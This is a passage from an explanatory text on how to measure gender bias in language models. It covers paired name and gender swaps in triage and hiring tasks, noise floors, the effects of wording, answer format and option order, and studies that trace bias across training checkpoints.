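EQUITRIAGE, the study of emergency patients by Young and Matthews, shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. They used records from a Boston emergency department, which include age, gender, complaint, vital signs and medications but no names. They added a first name typical of each patient's gender and race, then made a second version with the other gender. In one pair, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "DeShawn, 59-year-old male", with the same abdominal pain and rapid breathing. Five models rated the urgency of 9,346 such pairs from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent) under four prompting conditions, for 374,275 evaluations in all.

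In the table below, a ratio above 1 means that the woman got the less urgent level more often than the man. The net difference, calculated here from the flip rate and the ratio, is the share of pairs where the woman got that level minus the share where the man did.

| Model | Flip rate | Ratio | Net difference | Flip rate without name, age or gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | +4.4 points | 11.9% |
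| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | +1.7 points | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | +0.5 points | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 points | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 points | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute a flip rate of up to 5 percent to chance. All five models exceeded it, so they concluded that all five were systematically sensitive to gender. However, they measured the noise floor directly only for Gemini, at 0.4 percent. The nearly identical pairs in the last column give a rough estimate for the others. By that standard, the flip rates of DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron are no evidence of a gender effect. Those of Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano exceed the noise, so the edit itself changed some of these two models' answers.

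### Changing the name and the gender word separately

A change rate above the noise floor doesn't show that gender caused the changes. In a further experiment with Gemini, changing the patient's stated gender but not the name, such as making Keisha "male" instead of "female", altered 19.2 percent of the answers. Replacing the name with another from the same pool, such as Keisha with Aaliyah from the pool for Black women, altered 18.5 percent. Changing both the name and the gender altered only 11.7 percent.

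Changing Keisha to Aaliyah is a placebo edit because the patient's gender stays the same. Gender could account for 11.3 of the 11.7 points if the baseline is the repeated requests, but for none of them if the baseline is this same-gender name swap.

Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and gender word reinforce each other and make the answer more stable. That could explain why "Keisha, 59-year-old male" causes so many changes, but not why Aaliyah does. A simpler explanation is that they ran the separate swaps through a different service from the original texts. Removing both the name and the gender on that service also changed 18.0 percent of the answers. Since three such different edits gave nearly the same flip rate, much of it may come from the change of service. They also sent 500 original texts through the second service for the repeat test, so comparing those answers with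 the first service's would show how much the change of service contributed.

DeepSeek doesn't have this problem, because all its runs used the same service. Its flip rate was 9.9 percent for a new name of the same gender, 11.0 percent for a new gender word and 12.0 percent for both. All three are close to the 11.9 percent for pairs with no name, age or gender, so the flip rate contains almost no information about gender. But the ratios were 1.02 for the new name, 1.57 for the gender word and 2.15 for both, as one would expect if DeepSeek rated women as less urgent and a matching name strengthened the cue.

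The ratio has a weakness of its own, because noise pulls it towards 1. Suppose that noise flips a share n of the pairs, half in each direction, and that gender flips a further share g, always against women. Then:

flip rate = n + g

ratio = (n/2 + g) / (n/2) = 1 + 2g/n

net difference = g

If g is 2 points, the ratio is 1.4 when noise flips 10 percent of the pairs but only 1.1 when it flips 40 percent. The net difference is 2 points in both cases, so the five models compare differently on net difference than on ratio. Gemini and Nemotron have net differences of about the same size, against women in Gemini and against men in Nemotron, even though Gemini's ratio of 1.34 looks much more serious than Nemotron's 0.92.

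When Young and Matthews asked DeepSeek to reason step by step, its flip rate rose from 12.0 to 57.5 percent and its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35. The net difference against women grew from 4.4 to 8.6 points, so the lower ratio doesn't show an improvement. An instruction to ignore demographics raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7 to 34.3 percent, which the researchers interpret as greater sensitivity to gender. Mistral's ratio stayed close to even at 1.05, so the extra flips may be mostly noise. In GPT-4.1-Nano, the same instruction moved the net difference from 0.5 points against women to 4.2 points against men, a shift that noise alone wouldn't produce.

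The averages also hide large differences between patients. For chest pain, DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10, and Gemini's ratio was 4.83. A hospital that looked only at the overall figures would miss this disparity in the complaint for which a delay can be most dangerous.

### What blinding shows, and what age still carried

Once the name, age and gender are removed, the two versions of each pair are identical, so a model has no basis for favouring one. DeepSeek's ratio of 1.00 in that condition is therefore weaker evidence for blinding as a remedy than it appears. The pairs also can't show whether other details, such as a medication, still reveal a patient's gender, because both versions list the same medications.

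In another condition, the researchers removed the name and gender but kept the age. DeepSeek's ratio was then 1.25, and they concluded that age, alone or together with the clinical details, accounted for the rest of the bias. The evidence for this is weak because they compared these answers with the answers to the original texts, which still contained the patient's name and gender. The ratio of 1.25 could therefore come from the gender cue in the originals.

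The full pairs, where the woman and the man are the same age, give better evidence that age matters. Gemini's ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44, 1.66 for those aged 45 to 64, and 2.13 for those over 64. GPT-4.1-Nano's also rose with age, from 0.80 to 1.68, while DeepSeek's was highest in the middle group, at 2.90. A patient's age doesn't reveal their gender, but in some of these models it affects how much difference gender makes. The pattern also doesn't simply copy human bias, since in the heart attack research that Young and Matthews cite, younger women had the largest survival disadvantage compared with men of the same age.

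### What a name carries besides gender

A first name can also suggest race, age and social class, and some names are more common than others. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) separated several of these signals in five small open models. The researchers gave each model a sentence with a blank, such as one about somebody getting ready to start high school, and asked which of two names fitted better. The names came from lists of popular American baby names from the 1980s and 2010s.

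Across the models, the name's gender had the most influence of the four signals measured, followed by age, popularity and race. All five models favoured women's names. In Phi-3.5-mini, however, age and popularity both mattered more than gender. The order of the two names had more influence than any of these signals, and the models were 2.5 to 22 times as likely to choose the first name as the second.

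Some of the age effect is good guessing, since a person celebrating a 45th birthday is more likely to have a name that was popular in the 1980s. But the effect shows that models can infer age from a first name. A company that tests its hiring assistant with Jennifer and Liam is therefore changing the applicant's apparent age along with the gender. Bhetwal and colleagues didn't measure class.

Using many names for each gender reduces the risk that one unusual name decides the result. In the previous section, the company's assistant interviewed 54 percent of the women and 52 percent of the men. If interview rates for different names of the same gender typically vary by 2 points (one standard deviation), then testing one name per gender gives this 2-point gap a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, from name variation alone. With 20 names per gender, the standard error falls to 0.6 points.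 Sending more CVs under the same two names wouldn't help, because it would only measure the difference between those two names more precisely.

Adding more names doesn't remove other consistent differences between the women's names and the men's. If the women's names are mostly from the 1980s and the men's mostly from the 2010s, the average will still mix the effect of gender with that of age. The two pools have to match on whatever else the names signal. Young and Matthews used 20 names for each combination of gender and four racial groups, and kept race the same within every pair. A company could also match birth decade and popularity, using public records of baby names. Class is harder to match because those records don't include it.

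The company can also vary the name and the gender word independently, which gives four versions of each text: Keisha with "female", Keisha with "male", DeShawn with "female" and DeShawn with "male". It can then measure the effect of the word with the name held fixed, and the effect of the name with the word held fixed. The name-only swap in EQUITRIAGE doesn't separate these effects, because it replaced each name with another of the same gender. The two versions with a mismatched name and gender word will look odd, and a model may react to that, so the test should keep a few same-gender name swaps as placebos.

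### Why "male CEO" is an unusual phrase

Labels avoid the problems of names but introduce another one. People tend to state a category only when it is less expected, which linguists call markedness. Writers are more likely to call a man a "CEO" and a woman a "female CEO", so "male CEO" is rare in ordinary text. A test that adds "male" to one version and "female" to the other treats the two words as equivalent, although they are used differently in the model's training text.

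In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that markedness might explain. In their main experiments, which concern race, they inserted the names of six racial groups into sentence templates and had models label each sentence as negative, neutral or positive. One set of templates describes jobs, such as a cartoonist drawing cartoons, with a racial label placed before "cartoonist".

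Most models wrongly labelled sentences about White people as negative more often than average in at least one set of templates, and wrongly labelled them as positive less often. Sentences about African Americans often showed a similar pattern. The researchers doubt that the result for White people reflects real hostility. They suggest that training text rarely mentions that somebody is White, so a sentence that does is unfamiliar to the model. A smaller experiment gave similar results for sentences stating that somebody is male, though fewer were statistically significant.

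Markedness remains a hypothesis. Kohankhaki and colleagues write that testing it properly would probably require training a model from scratch on text that labels every group consistently. Some phrases may also have acquired negative associations of their own. "White heritage", for example, appears in racist writing. Such associations wouldn't explain why models also labelled descriptions of cartoonists as positive less often when the cartoonist was White.

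If the hypothesis is right, a test with explicit labels could make a model look biased against men when it is only reacting to an unusual phrase. Claude 2 and most of Havinga's decision models favoured women in questions that stated everyone's gender, and markedness could explain part of those gaps. The cause would then lie in both the weights and the context, because training creates the expectation that the test's wording violates. The gap might not appear in a hiring assistant that reads ordinary CVs, which rarely include the word "male".

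Adding a version without a gender label helps to check this. If "male CEO" scores lower than "CEO" and "female CEO" does not, the cause could be either the unusual wording of "male CEO" or a penalty for men. A test with names can help to separate the two, because giving a man's name is no more unusual than giving a woman's. The unlabelled version isn't a perfect baseline, since a model may already treat the CEO as a man.

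### Can anyone change only a person's gender?

Some philosophers and legal scholars object to the idea of changing gender while keeping everything else the same. Young and Matthews use a common definition of fairness, under which a decision about a person is fair if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different group. Critics reply that gender can't be changed on its own, because it affects how parents and teachers treat a child, which jobs seem open to that child later and how doctors respond to the same complaint. If Keisha had been a man, her medical history might have been different too. Changing only the name and gender word in her chart therefore doesn't show what her chart would have been if she were a man, and nobody knows exactly what that chart would contain.

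The objection also applies to the parts of the text that stay the same. A five-year career break may suggest childcare on a woman's CV and unemployment on a man's. The identical words give the reader different information, so on this view the test has not held everything else constant.

The usual reply is that a paired test measures how a model reacts to a cue, so it doesn't need to describe the same person in another world. Anyone with access to DeepSeek can compare its answers to two actual texts, one with "Keisha, 59-year-old female" and the other with "DeShawn, 59-year-old male" in her place. The comparison matters in practice because a woman and a man can arrive at a hospital with the same complaint and vital signs. If the model treats a career break differently on a woman's CV, that is also part of its reaction to the cue, and a company would want to know about it.

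A paired test, which changes only the applicant's gender, can miss a difference in how often a model selects men and women. Suppose a hiring model marks down every career break, and more women than men have one. The test puts the same break in both versions of an application and finds no gap, although the model would interview fewer women. To notice the difference, the company would need to compare outcomes for its real applicants. Whether the difference is unfair depends on whether the break matters for the job.

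The reply also doesn't solve the compound-treatment problem, because the tester knows exactly which words changed but not everything those words convey to the model. *Compared to What?* lists three ways to deal with this. A tester can define the change so narrowly that its versions no longer matter, show that the result is stable across several versions, or estimate an average over them. A company with little time can at least report which cue it changed.

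## Does the result hold under another wording or task format?

A paired test measures the gender gap in a single context, so its result may hold only for that prompt. A claim about the model, such as "this model favours women", covers many contexts. To support it, a tester also has to change the prompt while keeping the model and the gender cues the same. The tester can reword the request or change the task format, for example by asking for a choice between two applicants instead of a rating of each.

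### Five wordings of one question

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, whether they agreed with 200 statements that express stereotypes, and phrased the question in five equivalent ways. The answer changed at least once across the five wordings in 17.1 percent of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement.

Some of those answers would have changed without any rewording. For 320 of the combinations, the researchers also sent the same prompt three times, and 6.3 percent of the answers changed. With three different wordings, 10.5 percent changed on average. Rewording therefore added about 4 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.0 to 7.5), but repetition alone would account for more than half of the changes.

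The models' overall scores also changed with the wording. The share of stereotypes that a model agreed with varied by 5 percentage points between wordings for GPT-OSS 20B, by 14 for Llama-3 70B, and by amounts in between for the other six models. The ranking of the models changed less. Four of the five wordings reversed at most one of the 28 pairs of models relative to the pooled results, and the fifth reversed four. GPT-OSS 20B had the lowest score under all five, so a company choosing the least stereotyped of these models would have picked the same one each time, but a company with a maximum acceptable score might have passed a model under one wording and failed it under another.

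Only 20 of the 200 statements are purely about gender, so these figures describe stereotype tests in general. Agreement with stereotypes is also a different measure from a gender gap. A new wording that raises a model's scores for women and men equally leaves the gap unchanged.

*When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) reports the effect of paraphrasing a prompt that asks for ratings of 5,280 items on a scale from 0 to 3. The average ratings moved by between 0.04 and 0.27, but all four differences between paired items kept their direction. The gender difference was the least certain of the four, but it was so small that its statistical significance changed even without the paraphrase. Two runs of the original prompt gave −0.0117 and −0.0095, and only one of these was significant.

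### When the prompt looks like a bias test

Some changes of wording also reveal what the test is about. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, examined two of these changes, mentioning gender and adding an instruction. They gave six open models, from the Phi, Mistral, Llama, Vicuna and Qwen families, descriptions of people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache, and recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". One of their four tasks used every combination of the two changes:

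| | No instruction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Gender not mentioned** | "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear long hair is" | "What word immediately comes to mind when you hear long hair?" |
| **Gender mentioned** | "The gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind when I hear long hair is" | "What gendered pronoun immediately comes to mind when you hear long hair?" |

The other three tasks used two or three of the combinations, because a multiple-choice question, for example, doesn't work without an instruction.

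Gao and Kreiss measured the shift between two prompts by adding the absolute changes in the shares of "he", "she" and "they" and halving the total. If "he" falls from 60 to 20 percent, "she" falls from 30 to 20 percent and "they" rises from 10 to 60 percent, the shift is (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. Most of the models had an average shift of about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction, though it had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompts looked more like a bias test, "they" became more likely and "he" less likely, while the change in "she" varied between models.

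Part of this shift may come from the tasks themselves. In the multiple-choice task, the options included "He" and "She" when the prompt didn't mention gender, but "He" and "They" when it did, which made a move towards "they" more likely. In another task, the added words were an instruction to infer the person's gender. When the text gives no clear evidence of gender, "they" is a sensible answer whether or not the prompt resembles a test.

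Gao and Kreiss also made small edits to two earlier bias tests. The first test asks, for example, whether women or men prefer studying a subject. They put "Gender Bias Test:" in front of the unchanged question and ran it on four Flan-T5 models with two sets of questions. All eight bias scores fell. The largest model's score on the first set dropped from 0.80 to 0.19, and Flan-T5-large's scores changed sign on both sets, from 0.42 to −0.10 and from 0.35 to −0.14. The second test used Llama-2 and Vicuna models. When they added a clause about inferring the person's gender, all three bias measures fell in all four models. These models are old, and researchers would need to try a neutral prefix such as "Reading Test:" to show how much any added label lowers the scores. But a researcher who used only the original prompts would have reported a bias in Flan-T5-large that the added label reversed.

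A model may therefore look less biased in a test than it is in use. Its training text probably includes published bias tests and discussions of the right answers to them, and post-training may also reward careful answers to questions openly about gender. A model trained this way can learn to answer evenly when a prompt resembles a bias test, without learning to do so when a CV has a woman's name on it. A learned association between a kind of prompt and a kind of answer would be enough to cause this, and Gao and Kreiss don't claim that the models know they are being tested.

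Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested whether two closed models, including GPT-6 Luna, looked unbiased only under the exact wording of a geographic bias test. Neither model showed any sign of being less biased under the original wording than under four rewordings, one of which reversed the rating scale. The models are therefore unlikely to have merely learned to look unbiased on that one wording. But every version still asked openly how intelligent or moral the people in a place are, so a model that reacts to the topic would have recognised it each time.

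Drawing attention to gender doesn't always shrink a gap either. In a CV test described below, adding the line "Gender: Female" or "Gender: Male" to CVs that already had names raised the share of women chosen from 56.9 to 58.9 percent.

### Rating one applicant or choosing between two

Rozado (2026) ran that test in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, giving 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asking which candidate was better qualified. Rozado submitted each pair twice, swapping the names the second time. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 valid answers, the models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time, and the preference was statistically significant in every model. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and balanced the labels, the preference disappeared,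 so the names had caused it.

The models also rated the same CVs one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 10. Women's average rating was only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men's, and no single model showed a significant difference. A company that tested its assistant only with ratings would have missed the consistent preference for women that appeared when the models compared CVs in pairs.

One reason is that a choice doesn't allow ties, so a slight preference can decide between two CVs that would both get an 8. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If a model compared two ratings that varied at random around their averages, a gap of 0.09 standard deviations between the averages would lead it to choose the woman in about 52.5 percent of pairs. That is 2.5 points above an even split, just over a third of the observed 6.9 points. The estimate is rough because whole-number ratings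 hide small preferences.

Other irrelevant details also swayed the choice. Candidates with pronouns after their names, such as "she/her" or "he/him", won 53 percent of the time against candidates without them. The order mattered far more, as the models chose the first candidate in 63.5 percent of cases. Since the woman came first in half of the presentations, the two overall figures also give the result for each order:

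| | Woman chosen | Man chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Woman listed first | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| Man listed first | 43.4% | 56.6% |

A tester who always listed the man first would have concluded that the models favoured men. Swapping the names removed this error from Rozado's average, but a company that always lists applicants in the same order would still get decisions biased by that order.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found a difference similar to Rozado's with material other than CVs. They rewrote existing bias benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, so that the same content appeared both as a question about one person and as a comparison between two. For example, a model might be asked whether a school should hire Mary, or whether it should hire Mary or James. In a set of scenarios where someone receives a benefit, all ten main models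 favoured women in the comparison, though some only slightly. Llama-3.1-70B chose the woman about 88 percent of the time when it reasoned step by step and 62 percent when it answered directly. When asked about one person at a time, it showed almost no gap between women and men. A model that answers "yes" to both Mary and James has no gap by definition, so part of this contrast comes from how the two formats measure preference.

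When Llama could decline to answer, it chose "Prefer not to answer" in 92 percent of comparisons, but its remaining choices still favoured one gender. When told to answer at random, it still chose the woman in about 86 percent of cases.

The direction of the bias depended on the question. The models that gave women the benefits also tended to follow gender stereotypes in other benchmarks and attributed toxic statements mostly to men. The difference between formats disappeared when the text contained enough information to determine the answer. Rozado's CVs were closely matched, so the preference for women would probably be smaller if the applicants clearly differed in quality, but Rozado didn't test this.

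Asking for free text can also change the result. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tests three small models on 360 gender questions, asked as multiple choice, as rating scales and as open questions. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. In one item, a girl finds a maths class too easy, a boy fears failing it, and the model must say who is bad at maths. Llama 8B chose the girl in multiple choice but answered "Neither of them" in free text.

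Lower scores in free text don't necessarily mean less bias. The models avoided definite answers more often in free text, and the model that classified their replies may have counted some vague ones as neutral. On the rating scales, strong agreement with some stereotypes partly cancelled out strong disagreement with others, so the average was near zero even though many ratings were extreme. In multiple choice, changing the order of the options sometimes reversed the apparent direction of the bias.

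### Why two hiring studies seem to disagree

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, also made models choose between a man and a woman, but concluded that most tend to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs. They used 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal. For each, they asked six open models whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who had the same skills and background, and then reversed the order of the two titles.

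| Model | Women chosen, "Mr." first | Women chosen, "Ms." first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

Even with "Mr." first, only three of the six models chose men more often, so these rates don't show a general preference for men. Ministral almost always chose whichever title came first, which explains why it chose women only 1.4 percent of the time in this order. Its average across the two orders is close to even. Across all six models, women received 47 percent of the recommendations with "Mr." first and 73 percent with "Ms." first. The average, 60 percent, is close to Rozado's 56.9 percent, so much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from the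 order of the titles.

The choice of models explains some of the remaining difference between the two studies. Qwen2.5-7B favoured men strongly in both orders and Llama-3.1-8B favoured them moderately, while Gemma-2-9B strongly favoured women. Gemma-2-9B also favoured women when Rozado tested it as one of 22 models. A larger share of models like Qwen would have moved the overall result towards men.

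The prompts differed as well. Rozado's models read two full CVs and explained their choice, while Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's prompts required a two-word answer and gave no information about the candidates except their titles. With so little information, a model may rely more on the advertisement and on stereotypes about the job. Llama-3.1 recommended women more often when an advertisement mentioned writing or recruitment, and less often when it mentioned coding or hardware. Rozado's models also chose women more often in professions where more women work, but they preferred women in all 70 professions, though not significantly for carpenters. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* suggests that task framing and gendered language in job descriptions may determine which gender a model favours, which is consistent with both findings.

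What counts as favouring men also differs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also adjusted each model's threshold so that women received half of the recommendations. Most models still recommended women for lower-paid jobs than men. A model can therefore choose women as often as men, or more often, and still direct them towards lower-paid jobs.

The studies used different models, advertisements and prompts, so they don't show how much each difference contributed. An easy first step would be to give Rozado's CV pairs to Qwen2.5-7B. If Qwen then favoured women, its earlier preference for men probably came from the short prompt or the Indian advertisements. If it still favoured men, the model would be the more likely cause.

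### Do benchmark scores predict bias in realistic tasks?

Many developers report scores on standard bias benchmarks. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the model with the best score is also the least biased in realistic tasks, using seven models from the Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM families. In one benchmark question, the model had to decide whether "she" in a short sentence referred to the physician or the secretary. In the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain occupation, descriptions of imaginary software users, and exercises for English learners.

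The researchers compared the models on three measures: how far the texts followed occupational stereotypes, how far each occupation was from an even split between men and women, and whether men or women were more common overall. These measures can give different results. For example, a model that makes every nurse a woman and every carpenter a man could produce equal numbers of men and women overall while following the stereotypes completely.

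Among the three Llama-2 models, the one with 13 billion weights was the least biased on the benchmark by all three measures. But it was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons on the three realistic tasks, while picking a model at random would be right in three on average. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories didn't predict one for English exercises.

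These models are old and few, and each task used a single prompt, so some of the disagreement may come from wording instead of the task. However, Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Sorokovikova and colleagues that also found differences between tasks, with negligible bias in benchmark answers and the most pronounced bias in advice on salary negotiations. One possible reason, based on Gao and Kreiss's prompts, is that a benchmark question makes its purpose more obvious than a request for salary advice does. A benchmark can still reveal a problem, but a good score is weak evidence that a hiring assistant treats women and men alike. The company has to test the task the assistant performs, including company details that can bring a bias back.

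### How many wordings and formats are enough?

Whether a test needs more than one prompt depends on the claim being tested. A company that will use one fixed prompt can test just that prompt, with many CVs and names, unless it wants to know whether a future edit might change the result. Testing a claim about the model requires samples of both prompts and CVs.

Gan and colleagues estimated how much a broader sample helps. They averaged each model's answers over 360 prompts covering 18 conditions, which differed in the task, the role given to the model, the perspective or the tone. They then repeatedly drew 200 of each model's answers and checked how close the resulting score came to the full average.

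| Conditions covered by the 200 answers | Average error | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 points | 20.6% |
| 4 | 6.3 points | 12.1% |
| 9 | 3.8 points | 8.1% |
| 18 | 1.9 points | 5.7% |

The broader tests used no more answers than the narrower ones. Drawing 200 answers at random from the whole collection also gave an average error of 1.9 points, so careful planning wasn't necessary. The result in the last row is better than a real test would achieve, because a real test can't cover every prompt people might use.

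The company from the earlier example can do a similar calculation for its gap of 2 points in favour of women, which had a standard error of 0.8 points from its 1,000 CVs. Suppose that the true gap varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the company spreads the CVs over k wordings, the standard error of the average gap is

√(2² / k + 0.8²)

With one wording, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the company can't tell whether the model favours women across wordings in general. It falls to 1.0 with ten wordings and 0.9 with twenty. After about ten wordings, in this example, adding CVs would reduce it more than adding wordings. The company can estimate the variation between wordings from a small first round, and if it is larger than 2 points, the company will need more wordings.

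Testing more wordings can't replace testing a second task format. When Gan and colleagues turned the same 200 statements into four kinds of task, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once, compared with at most 4 under any single rewording. Gerszberg and colleagues likewise conclude from their hiring questions that measuring a model's underlying bias takes several different probes. No study sets a firm minimum, but a reasonable test of a hiring model would use about ten wordings in each of at least two formats, one in which the model rates each candidate alone and one in which it compares two candidates, shown in both orders.

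The company should report the results for each format separately. When Rozado had models choose between two candidates, they chose women 13.8 percentage points more often than men, but when the models rated candidates one at a time, the difference between men's and women's ratings was negligible. An average of the two results would be misleading both for a company that ranks its finalists against each other and for one that scores every applicant alone.

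## What evidence places gender bias in the weights?

A gender gap that persists across several wordings and formats does not show that training caused it, because these tests change only the prompt. Stronger evidence comes from comparing copies of a model saved at different stages of training, or from training several models on the same data. Some researchers also change the numbers inside a network while it produces an answer.

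### Gaps that survive a change of prompt

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, had language models rate applicants for teaching jobs in a large American school district. They made eight versions of each of 801 real applications, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, according to an earlier version of the study, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. The models tended to rate women slightly higher than men with the same application. The study's supplemental material lists eleven models and estimates that such differences would change hiring rates by a few percentage points.

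The researchers then reworded the prompt four times by having GPT-4 translate it into another language and back. In four other variants, they dropped the request for a written summary, left out the interview transcript, moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination. The general pattern of higher ratings for women persisted in all eight variants.

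Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where one of the researchers works, infers from this robustness that the disparities are "embedded in how the models were trained or aligned". The researchers themselves call the cause unclear and offer post-training as a hypothesis.

Their caution is justified. They ran the eight variants only on GPT-3.5, so the results don't show whether the gap persists in the other ten models. Eight prompts are also a small sample. If they were chosen at random from all the prompts an employer might write, and 31 percent of those prompts produced no gap, the sample would include none of that 31 percent about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

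All eight variants also used the same teaching job. Two thirds of the real applicants were women, and Rozado's models chose women more often in professions where more women work. If GPT-3.5 favours women because the job is teaching, the gap would appear in all eight variants but might disappear for an engineering job.

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, found a bias that was consistent across 42 prompt templates, but in the opposite direction. When asked for advice about a named person, for example in negotiations over a car, models gave advice that disadvantaged names associated with women. Both studies included a version of GPT-4. Each found a stable pattern within its own family of prompts, so neither shows that the models favour one gender in general.

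### Comparing a model before and after each training stage

To test the effect of training, a researcher has to keep the text fixed and change the weights. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints of open models on the same pairs of sentences, using a test that doesn't require models to follow instructions. Both sentences in a pair are about the same group, but one fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it, such as a sentence calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent. A score above 50 percent means the model more often gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability.

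In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply during the first 7 percent of pre-training, the stage that produces the base model. Later stages, including post-training, changed the overall score little. The model's stereotypes also tended to be stronger for words that the training text paired unusually often. This correlation was absent before training and became significant within the first 2,000 steps.

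The study also compared 25 models trained with the same settings on different text. The gender scores were closer to 50 percent on both sets of sentences when the training text left out Reddit. This is more direct evidence than a gap that survives new prompts, because the training changed while the test sentences stayed the same. However, the researchers trained only one model on each mixture of text. In ten runs of another model that differed only in random seed, which affects the starting weights and the order of the data, the overall score varied little, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. Several runs with and without Reddit would show whether its effect on the gender scores is larger than the variation between seeds.

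Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pre-training. Their evidence doesn't quite support that, because post-training mainly teaches a model how to answer in conversations, and the test sentences aren't conversations. Post-training could therefore change the bias in a model's conversational answers without changing these scores.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested the base model of OLMo 3 and three later checkpoints, taken after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and after training on tasks that a program can check. Each checkpoint wrote stories about people in 15 occupations without being told their gender. A separate model then inferred each person's gender from the story.

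| Checkpoint | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% interval | If the base model chose a woman 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| After preferences | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| After checkable tasks | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

The largest increase in the share of women, from the base model to the first of these checkpoints, is also the hardest to interpret because both the weights and the prompt changed. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a first-person description and the opening of a story to continue. They instructed the later checkpoints to write about a person. Either change could have caused the increase. The prompt stayed the same across the three later checkpoints, but their intervals overlap so widely that the further rise may be chance.

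The person's gender depended far more on the occupation than on the training stage. The odds that the person was a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that post-training made women more common across occupations but the base model's stereotypes persisted.

This is compatible with the stable scores that Yahia and colleagues found. Both sentences in each of their pairs describe the same group, so a general tendency to write about women would largely cancel out. Pre-training may therefore produce most of the stereotypes, while post-training may add the tendency to write about women. However, the two studies used different generations of OLMo, and neither tested decisions about applicants. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested hiring decisions across OLMo checkpoints, but it examined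 age bias, which worsened mainly during training on example answers.

Even when a training stage changes a bias, it can be hard to tell which documents caused the change. Gadhia and colleagues searched the example answers used to train OLMo 3 and found 7.7 percent more female words than male ones, but mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly about men. Neither count explains why the stories shifted so far towards women.

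### From web text to a finished model

Su, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SPAGBias*, tried to trace associations between gender and urban places through the whole process. They asked six chat models whether men or women were more likely to be found in each of 62 places, such as a kitchen, a garage or a hospital. Every model showed significant gender preferences, ranging from 32 places for the most balanced model to all 62 for the least balanced.

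The same associations also appeared at earlier stages of model development. In C4, a large collection of web text, words for women appeared disproportionately often with private spaces. Two reward models, which score answers for use in post-training, associated women with kitchens and men with garages. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example instructions and answers, made some corrections in Llama-3-8B but left the main pairings largely unchanged.

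Su and colleagues conclude that the bias is embedded and reinforced at every stage. The similarities between stages suggest that the association is widespread, but they don't show that one stage passed it to the next. The study used C4 as a stand-in for the models' actual training text. Both reward models are based on Llama models, so they may have inherited the association rather than added to it. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't rigorously compare the stages of a single model and that their results show trends, not causes.

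The before-and-after comparison follows one model, but the tuned version of Llama-3-8B was very sensitive to the order of the options. When the researchers reversed "men or women", its share of "men" answers differed by an average of 55 percentage points from its share under the other wordings. All six models still had significant preferences when the researchers pooled five wordings, so option order doesn't fully explain the associations, but it could distort an estimate of how much instruction tuning changed them.

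### Training two base models on each other's data

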